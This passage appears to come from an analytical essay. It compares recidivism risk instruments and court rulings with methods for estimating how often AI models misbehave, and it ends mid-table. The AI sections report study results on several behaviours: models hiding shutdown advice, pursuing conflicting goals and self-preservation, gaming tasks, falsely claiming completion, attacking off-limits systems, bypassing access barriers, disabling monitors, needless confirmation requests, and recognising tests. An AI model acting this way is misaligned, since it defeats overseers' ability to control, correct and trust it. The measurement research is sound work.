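Two supreme courts have considered instruments that nobody had checked on the relevant population. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a commercial instrument that rates a defendant's risk from one to ten. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge cited his high COMPAS scores among the reasons for ruling out probation. A defence expert testified that a judge could not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

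The court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it. It allowed the use of COMPAS at sentencing but required warnings. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that judges must be told that the instrument compares defendants with a national sample and that nobody has tested it on a Wisconsin sample. Another warning, as worded by CloudNine, a legal technology company, is that such tools must be "constantly monitored and re-normed for accuracy".

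The ruling thus acknowledges both problems, that populations differ and that they change over time. But a judge who is warned only that a score may be inaccurate doesn't know whether it is too high or too low, or by how much. The judge could learn this from a local E/O index reported with its interval.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada found that the prison service had broken the law by not checking whether its risk instruments were valid for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep information about offenders "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". Seven of the nine judges held that this duty covers the results of risk instruments, and that research on Indigenous prisoners would have been feasible. The other two thought the duty covered only factual records, such as a prisoner's age and convictions, so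 the service had to record scores correctly but did not have to test the instruments.

Ewert's equality claim failed partly because he had not proved that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, but he still won on the duty of accuracy. In effect, the service has to look for errors before a prisoner can prove one, which is sensible because only the service has the files and outcomes of thousands of men. Matychuk notes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the tools' scores can affect security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted leave.

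A study that tests only how well the instrument ranks people would do little to meet that duty if the service also uses the probabilities, because the routine norms greatly underestimated recidivism among Indigenous men with low scores in Lee and colleagues' data. The words "up to date" might also cover norms that have become too old, although Ewert's case was about the population being assessed, not the age of the norms.

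Courts and defendants have since raised the same issue in criminal cases. In *R v Wolfleg* (2018), the Alberta Court of Appeal credited the Federal Court's original trial ruling, *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015), with drawing attention to the question of validity. In *R. v. Gracie* (2019), an Ontario case quoted in Alexi's *Is there any case law that supports the argument*, the appellant argued that *Ewert* undermined the experts' assessments of his risk. The statutory duty applies only to the prison service, so in a criminal trial *Ewert* is used to argue about how much weight the evidence deserves.

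### A model report for a score of 4

The following report uses the invented service from the earlier calibration example.

> Mr A scored 4 on Static-99R at release. In routine Canadian samples, 74% of men scored lower, 11% scored the same and 15% scored higher. The 2021 norms for routine samples give men with this score a 9.2% rate of new charges or convictions for a sexual offence within five years (95% interval 8.4% to 10.1%). These norms have been too high for this service, predicting 86 recidivists among 1,000 men released here when 60 reoffended. Corrected for that difference, the five-year estimate for a score of 4 is 6.4% (95% interval 5.0% to 8.2%). Of 100 such men, about 6 would have a new charge or conviction and about 94 would not. The evaluator chose the routine norms because Mr A's STABLE-2007 score of 6 is close to the average in routine samples. The high-risk/high-need norms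 would give 17.3% (14.5% to 20.5%) before any local correction. These figures leave out undetected offences, and Mr A's risk may be higher or lower because of factors that Static-99R does not measure.

The corrected estimate uses the intercept shift of −0.40 already calculated for this service, and its interval reflects only chance variation in the 60 local recidivists. The report gives no ten-year rate because the service has only five years of follow-up. An evaluator who needs one could quote the published 13.9%, but should say that nobody has checked it locally.

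The model's explanation of the interval also differs from the one in the workbook's templates. Their suggested wording is that between 8 and 10 of every 100 men with this score would reoffend. But the interval of 8.4% to 10.1% describes uncertainty about the average rate, and results for any particular 100 men vary much more. Even if the true rate were exactly 9.2%, anywhere from 4 to 15 of them could easily reoffend.

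All these rates are measured from the day of release. If Mr A is assessed again after five years in the community without a new sexual offence, his score will no longer reflect his risk, and the evaluator should use the workbook's adjustment for offence-free time. A new conviction for a non-sexual offence sets that adjustment back by about 3.3 years.

For a commitment hearing, the evaluator would add the twenty-year projections, which are 17.2% in the routine table and 32.2% in the high-risk one. Both are well below 50%, so a prosecutor arguing that Mr A is more likely than not to reoffend would need strong evidence beyond his score.

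## Whether an AI model's measured propensity holds outside the test

An AI model's propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way under stated conditions, as distinct from whether it can. To estimate one, researchers choose a behaviour, such as hiding a message from a user, and run the model many times through a set of test situations in which it could occur. A grader, usually another AI model, reads each transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. If it occurred in 30 of 1,000 runs, the measured propensity is 3%.

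An AI model's measured propensity, like a recidivism rate, describes the population it was measured on, in this case a set of test situations rather than a group of released men. A company that expects a measured rate of 3% to hold in its own product assumes that its users will put the model in a similar mix of situations.

An AI model's propensities are in some ways easier to measure than a person's risk of reoffending. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail and run it again, and they don't have to wait five years for the outcome. They also see what the model did in every run, whereas some offending goes undetected. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The men in the samples used for Static-99R's norms could not have changed their behaviour for the researchers, who looked up their records years later.

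The grader can also misread a transcript, which matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

### One model in eleven environments

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces over 628,653 runs. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They counted behaviour as unsanctioned if the model acted on its own in a way that broke norms or went against people's intentions. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the runs using a written description of the behaviour to look for in each environment. The table shows results for two Anthropic models.

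| The model's job | Behaviour counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company email assistant | Unsanctioned handling of an alert | 6% | 89% |
| Company email assistant | Leaking information (two versions) | 0% | 0% |
| Spam filter | Marking a security alert about an AI as spam | 0% | 29% |
| Personal assistant | Not sending an email that the user asked for, opposing a purchase of computer chips | 14% | 59% |
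| Sorting a chief executive's messages | Hiding advice to drop the AI or cancel plans for it (three versions) | 0% | 3–4% |
| Security analyst | Not escalating an AI's attempt to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 0% |
| Security analyst | Not flagging a wrong automated decision | 0% | 30% |
| Reviewing test transcripts from its own copies | Recommending release although the copies had gamed their tests | 0% | 0% |

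Opus 4.5 had no unsanctioned runs in the transcript-review environment, but with only 313 runs, its true rate could still be just under 1%. At that rate, 100,000 uses would include about 950 cases.

The overall misbehavior rate for Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 depends heavily on how much each test environment counts. Pooling all of Opus 4.5's runs gives 6.4%, but two-thirds of those runs took place in the two environments where it misbehaved. If every environment counts equally, the rate is 1.8%. For GPT-5.2, the same two methods give 3.9% and 2.5%. Opus 4.5 therefore looks worse than GPT-5.2 when runs are pooled and better when environments count equally. Järviniemi and colleagues chose the number of runs to make their statistical estimates more precise, not to imitate real use. Estimating a rate for real use requires situations from real use, which deployment simulation provides by replaying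 real past conversations with a new model.

The differences between environments are also far larger than those between recidivism samples. At a score of 2, Static-99R's routine and high-risk tables differ by 0.97 in log odds, whereas the alert and message-sorting environments differ by about 5.5 for Haiku 4.5.

Some of the behaviour counted may be harmless. In the chip-buying environment, the models often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The researchers accept that this could be sensible caution, although they had made the decision urgent. Opus 4.5's 14% would mislead a company that wanted to know how often the model sabotages its users.

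### What raised and lowered the rate

The researchers varied twelve features of the environments. Six were "strategic", meaning that they affect whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals:

- whether the model's instructions give it a goal;
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want;
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction;
- whether anyone will review its actions;
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything;
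- whether its written reasoning is supposedly private.

The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label for the model's reasoning. For each run, the researchers drew a setting for every factor at random and then fitted a logistic model:

logit(p) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

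Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, F₁ to F₁₂ are the factor settings, and each c is the amount a setting adds to the log odds. When the researchers combined models and environments, they kept the c terms the same but gave each pair of model and environment its own b. The c terms therefore correspond to B1 in the equation for Static-99R, and b corresponds to B0. The Bayesian analysis started from deliberately vague assumptions about every term and updated them with the data.

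Giving the model a goal and setting that goal against people's wishes both raised the rate of misbehaviour, and these were some of the largest effects. Instructions also had large effects, especially instructions not to do things people would disapprove of or about how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, though the clues about whether misbehaving would work were subtler than those about goals and threats.

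The rates in the table come from a mix of settings chosen to provoke misbehavior. The model had a conflicting goal in 75% of runs and faced replacement in half, but was told to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions in only 15%. In the chip-buying environment, the Claude 4.5 models almost never misbehaved without a goal conflict. Opus 4.5's 14% rate therefore implies about 19% with a conflict and close to zero without one. If 5% of otherwise similar real cases involved a conflict, its rate would be about 1%.

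This kind of reweighting only works if the factors have the same effects in the new setting, and some clearly don't. Adding irrelevant material raised the rate for Anthropic's models, lowered it for Meta's and hardly changed it for Google's. The effects of goals and goal conflicts were more consistent, and 92% of the significant ones were increases. But both effects shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models when the researchers left out four environments where the behaviour was open to interpretation. Lee and Hanson found that B1 was stable across ordinary releases, so correcting B0 may be enough for Static-99R, but a developer can't assume the same for an AI model.

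How the team built the environments also limits what the rates mean. The first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers rewrote them until some appeared. They tried each change on randomly chosen models and settings, which makes comparisons between factors fairer. But the environments still resemble a high-risk sample, because the researchers selected them for producing unsanctioned behaviour.

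### Propensity and ability

A high rate can also reflect incompetence. In the transcript-review environment, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B recommended release in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, but many models did not read all the transcripts. A more capable version with the same tendencies might score much lower.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a way to measure propensity separately. Standard models of test performance assume that more ability always helps. A tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong, so the researchers give each task an "ideal band" of propensity:

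P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

The model's propensity is θ, the band runs from L to U, and σ is the logistic function. The steepness a controls how quickly the chance of success falls outside the band, and A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle. If U is infinite, a higher propensity never lowers the chance of success, and the formula becomes the standard one for ability.

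One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest expected value, $15. On their scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 (reckless) to 1 (slightly too cautious). With a basic steepness of 1, which the method increases for narrow bands, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds 54% of the time, and a model at 2 succeeds 17% of the time.

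The researchers estimated θ for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each propensity and had GPT-4.1 assign each question a band. They then found the value of θ that best explained a model's right and wrong answers.

Adding propensity ratings to ability ratings slightly improved predictions on new benchmarks. The researchers trained random forests to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first using ratings of the abilities the question required, then adding ratings of the propensities it called for. On benchmarks left out of training, the addition raised the AUC by 0.019 on average, and 10 of 12 models showed a gain. On new questions from benchmarks used in training, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

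That is useful evidence that propensity adds predictive value beyond ability, but it doesn't show that a misbehaviour rate measured on one test will hold on another, because the outcome was a correct answer rather than misconduct and an AUC measures only ranking.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) came closer to testing whether a model's measured propensity holds outside the test. They used nine evaluations to measure how often 12 models showed behaviours such as lying under pressure, in different conditions. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in a particular school subject when the user objected. They then generated new scenarios from a description of each condition and measured the same model again. The new rates hardly predicted which of the original conditions had high rates for that model (an average correlation of 0.14). The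 other models' average rates in the original conditions predicted this much better (0.53).

For many behaviours, the exact situation seems to matter more than which model is in it. An exception was a set of tests on whether AI agents break a company's policies, where the average of other models had no predictive value (−0.09). When models were asked about their own behaviour from a description alone, their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual rates, and they understated harmful behaviour.

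### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is a test rather than real use. Researchers can look for remarks such as "This appears to be a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. They can also show a model transcripts and ask which ones are tests. This probably gives an upper limit on how often the model recognises tests unprompted, because it might never consider the question unless asked. With access to a model's internal activations, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined.

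*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main findings of 2025. Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts, and the best reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model using tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that such reasoning rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

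In their own tests of 12 models, Li and colleagues found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and changing the questions could move the AUC by up to 0.08. A small difference in awareness between two models may therefore come from the choice of transcripts or questions.

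Models mention tests much less often in some settings, so a rate of test awareness, like a rate of misbehaviour, is specific to the test that produced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate at which models mentioned tests stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

Awareness of being tested can bias a model's measured propensity in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples of both, from experiments that altered a model's internal activations to make it more or less aware of tests. A refusal of a harmful request turned into compliance in one case when awareness was increased, and in another when it was reduced.

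These are single examples, and it is unclear how often awareness matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. This distinction matters because a model that recognises tests but behaves the same anyway would not bias the measured rate.

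Simple arithmetic shows how much uncertainty awareness could add. If s is the share of runs in which the model voices suspicion of a test, then:

measured rate = s × rate with suspicion + (1 − s) × rate without suspicion

The next table applies this to the results of Järviniemi and colleagues, who also searched the models' reasoning for signs of suspicion. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates possible in the remaining runs, given the other two figures.

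| Model and environment | Unsanctioned | Voiced suspicion | Possible rate without suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, chip purchase | 14% | 6% | 9–15% |
| Opus 4.5, alert | 6% | 69% | 0–20% |
| Haiku 4.5, chip purchase | 59% | 19% | 49–74% |
| Haiku 4.5, transcript review | 0.5% | 91% | 0–5% |
| Haiku 4.5, alert | 89% | 96% | 0–100% |

Haiku 4.5's 89% result provides almost no information about runs in which the model did not suspect a test. The transcripts are public, so anyone could narrow these ranges by counting, but even an exact count would miss suspicion that the model didn't write down. High awareness did not always accompany the same behaviour, since Haiku 4.5 also voiced suspicion in more than 80% of runs in both leaking environments and almost never leaked anything. The researchers considered estimating the effect of awareness on behaviour but found no strong evidence either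 way in their data.

### Languages, prompts and tools

A developer who tests a model in English may release it to people who write in dozens of languages. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour of one model from China, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in six languages. An AI grader scored conversations from 1 to 10 for five behaviours related to scheming (secretly pursuing goals that people don't want), such as deception and self-preservation. The average score was about 2.1 in Chinese and English, which probably make up most of the training data, and between 2.6 and 3.2 in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

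Truong and colleagues describe this as a 34% difference, but the gap falls to about 18% without self-preservation. The scores also measure how severe the grader thought the behaviour was, not how often it occurred, and the same grader may judge some languages more harshly than others. The result is a good reason to test in more languages, but developers can't use it to correct an English rate.

Refusals also vary with language. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a Llama model's refusal rates when translating criminal-law material ranged from 4.6% in Italian to 8.8% in German. Language can also affect how models that work together rate one another. In an experiment in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), agents working in Greek scored those working in Turkish about one standard deviation lower than they scored those working in Western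 European languages. Research on these differences is growing, but *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications in which English-only work still dominated.

Language is only a rough stand-in for user group, because people who share a language may ask for very different things. A hospital and a video game company could both use a model in English and still need separate estimates of its propensity.

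A developer can deliberately shift a model's propensity through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions to the model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each model seven prompts that pushed it towards or away from a propensity by varying amounts. For most combinations of model and propensity, the intended and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included Nemotron's introversion, which hardly responded (0.12). A company that writes its own system prompt should therefore repeat the measurement with that prompt, even if it uses the same model.

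Smaller changes in settings can also affect a model's measured propensity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in their tasks slightly more often when set to reason for longer, though the size of the effect varied substantially between models.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, which act through software tools, in 400 scenarios with tools from 28 fields. Giving an agent a long-term goal increased scheming the most, which agrees with the effect of goals in *Propensity Inference*. Telling agents that someone would monitor their actions but not their reasoning increased scheming in several of the models, so oversight in the real product may not make the true rate lower than the test rate.

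The benchmark can't show how much the tools matter, because the job and setting change along with them from one scenario to the next. To measure their effect, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task with different sets of tools and compare how often it schemes. The benchmark's scheming rates would also be too high for ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during a trial run, with a long-term goal and a hint to encourage scheming.

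## Forecasting misbehaviour rates for a new model version and its users

Before releasing a new model, a developer has test results for it and records of users' conversations with the previous version, but no record of real use of the new one. Deployment simulation replays those conversations with the new model and counts how often the model misbehaves. This rate describes ordinary users, much as Static-99R's routine norms describe ordinary released offenders, and the developer can compare it with the rate in real use a few weeks after release.

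*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 that reason before they answer. The whole team works for OpenAI, so the models' developer also chose the behaviours, graded the replies and held the data.

### Replaying past conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
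2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model label every reply for each behaviour, using fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After release, use the same grader and instructions on a sample of real replies, and compare.

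The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence on the model. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. All were uncommon, and the most frequent in GPT-5.4, inventing facts, occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 replies.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers used conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex, and other companies' software that uses the models. A law firm that uploads contracts, or a company that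 has built its own product on GPT-5.4, therefore can't assume that these rates apply to it.

If a grader misses half of all invented facts in both samples, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half the true rate. Undetected offences cause the same problem in recidivism forecasts.

The team made its GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the real rates, but its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. It registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

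### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of hard prompts, which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. They resemble a high-risk sample. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the hard prompts on harassment, but only 0.06% of its real replies contained harassment. OpenAI can still use them to judge whether a new model will be better or worse than the last.

Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases (12 of 13) where a content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, compared with 54% (7 of 13) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt and the test therefore gave no direction. Without those three cases, simulation's advantage is much smaller, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

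The forecast rates were also roughly the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so with a typical error, the actual rate for a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 might be 15 or about 7. The next table shows eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, with the E/O index calculated from them.

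| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | E/O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.39 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 0.84 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 0.58 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 0.64 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.05 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.28 |
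| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |

Recidivism tables usually err by predicting too much, but these forecasts were more often too low (for 12 of the 20 behaviours).

Across 60 forecasts for three versions, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. Like an AUC, the correlation would stay the same if every forecast were ten times too high.

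Assuming that the old rate will not change is the harder baseline to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count. The simulation did better than the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (P = 0.66). Two large misses, on invented facts and calculator hacking, outweighed a large success on lying about tools. The team had earlier miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and they reported the corrected result, which was less favourable to the simulation.

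Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8. I would not give that figure much weight, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those cases, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. A developer can see only where the simulation predicts a change. In the published figures, eight forecasts differed from the old rate, GPT-5.2's, by a factor of at least 1.5, and only four of them were more accurate than the old rate.

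### The rise in calculator hacking that the forecast missed

Calculator hacking means using the web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting the result as a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that its rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Chance can't explain a miss this large. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three flagged replies. Three cases are consistent with a true rate in the simulation as high as about 4 per 100,000, but not with a rate of 35 per 100,000.

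The researchers could separate two other causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on its own real conversations. Any difference between the two simulated rates must come from a change in what users asked. Any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the simulation itself, because the model and the conversations are now the same:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / second simulated rate) × (second simulated rate / forecast)

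The change in conversations altered no behaviour's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the second simulation would therefore have given at most about 4 per 100,000 (1.7 × 2.5). The simulated environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that most such errors arose because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

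This is like a local recidivism study that counted something different from the norms, in a population that had hardly changed. This explanation is more hopeful because engineers can fix a simulation but can't control what users will ask. It is also a reason to find the cause before adjusting the numbers, since multiplying later forecasts of calculator hacking by 21 would make them far too high once OpenAI had repaired the software.

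The automated search did better than the forecast. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if it had been run on simulated conversations with that model. But this is only one behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it. It was also the most common misalignment they measured in GPT-5.1, so the search could have missed a rarer one.

### When the users change

The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to see how much the choice of conversations matters. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts based on replies to 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons,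 while guessing would give 50%.

That is surprisingly good for conversations up to three years old, and it matters because outsiders have little else to work with. OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that the best evidence about real behaviour often depends on data only the developer holds. Outsiders also can't usually read the model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar faults from 2.5 to 3.1 times, though the difference could be chance. WildChat may work less well for another company's models, because its users were all ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to check this against their own traffic.

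Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. For a typical behaviour, the weekly rate varied more while one version was in use than it changed from one version to the next. The difference between versions was larger only for the behaviours that changed most. Part of the drift may come from OpenAI's occasional updates to the models' standing instructions between releases.

A seasonal change in users could have the same effect. Suppose a model invents facts in 200 of every 100,000 replies about homework and in 20 of every 100,000 other replies. If homework makes up 10% of conversations in term time and 2% in the holidays, the overall rate falls from 38 to about 24 per 100,000 without any change in the model. A developer can reweight the forecast for the expected mix only if it knows the rate for each kind of conversation.

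The simplest remedy is to use newer conversations. The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations that were between about 6 and 15 weeks older than the real replies used to check it, and the researchers now think that using only the most recent weeks might have worked better. Doing so would shrink the sample, which matters most for rare behaviours. People change how they use a chatbot much faster than prison populations change, so even a 15-week gap can matter, although it is very short compared with the age of Static-99R's norms.

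### Whether the model can tell

Another advantage of replayed conversations over invented tests is that they look real. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

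Unprompted remarks about being evaluated were much rarer. In alignment tests, the model reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

Realistic tests are harder to build for coding agents, because they work through tools. A single task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and a developer can't run an untested model on live systems to see what it does. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge shown a real and a simulated ending side by side picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the second model didn't have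 the extra material, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time.

The match was less close for a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the judge, a newer model, picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

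That much awareness would not by itself hide a high rate of misbehaviour. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's replies (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking. Even if all 34 came from the tasks in which Astra expressed no suspicion, the rate in those tasks would be only 0.069%. Unstated suspicion is a greater worry, especially as OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

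### The same two models on different tests

The simulation of coding tasks also suggests that Astra misbehaves less than Sol, with 34 serious flags against Sol's 73 on the same tasks. The ratio of these counts has an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

Other tests of the two models give conflicting results on whether Astra is better at all. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs,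 compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The table lists this result alongside others from OpenAI's system card, including one from Apollo Research.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completing an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacking an off-limits service during a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
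| OpenAI: causing an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Apollo Research: falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The log odds rose by 1.8 from Sol to Astra on AISI's test and fell on all the others. A single correction for the new version would therefore be wrong for at least one of these behaviours, even though the first two tests both concern attacks on systems outside the task.

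AISI tested the models under unusual conditions. The models faced difficult cyber tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off, and other AI models simulated every tool response, so the attacks reached no real systems. In the runs that OpenAI describes, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they restricted the scope more explicitly. The 12% is lower than the 29.2%, probably because the two figures cover different sets of runs.

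Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it is unclear how far this affected its behaviour. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, we could infer little about real use from the 29.2%. But simulation can't fully explain such behaviour. In a separate cyber test with live internet access, AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two.

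Some behaviours hardly change between versions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would have been a good forecast for both successors. Using GPT-5.4's rate to forecast GPT-5.5's would have failed for supply-chain attacks, where GPT-5.5's rate was zero.

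### Which recidivism repairs carry over

If past forecasts were too low by a steady factor, the developer can multiply the next one by that factor, which is the direct counterpart of an intercept shift. Williams and colleagues list forecasts for nine kinds of harmful content in three successive versions, which is enough to try this. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were too low by an average factor of 1.38. The table applies that factor to the GPT-5.4 forecasts and compares the result with three alternatives. The observed total was 274 cases per 100,000 replies.

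| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Typical error | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's real rate | 1.6 times | 225 |
| Simulated rate | 1.5 times | 208 |
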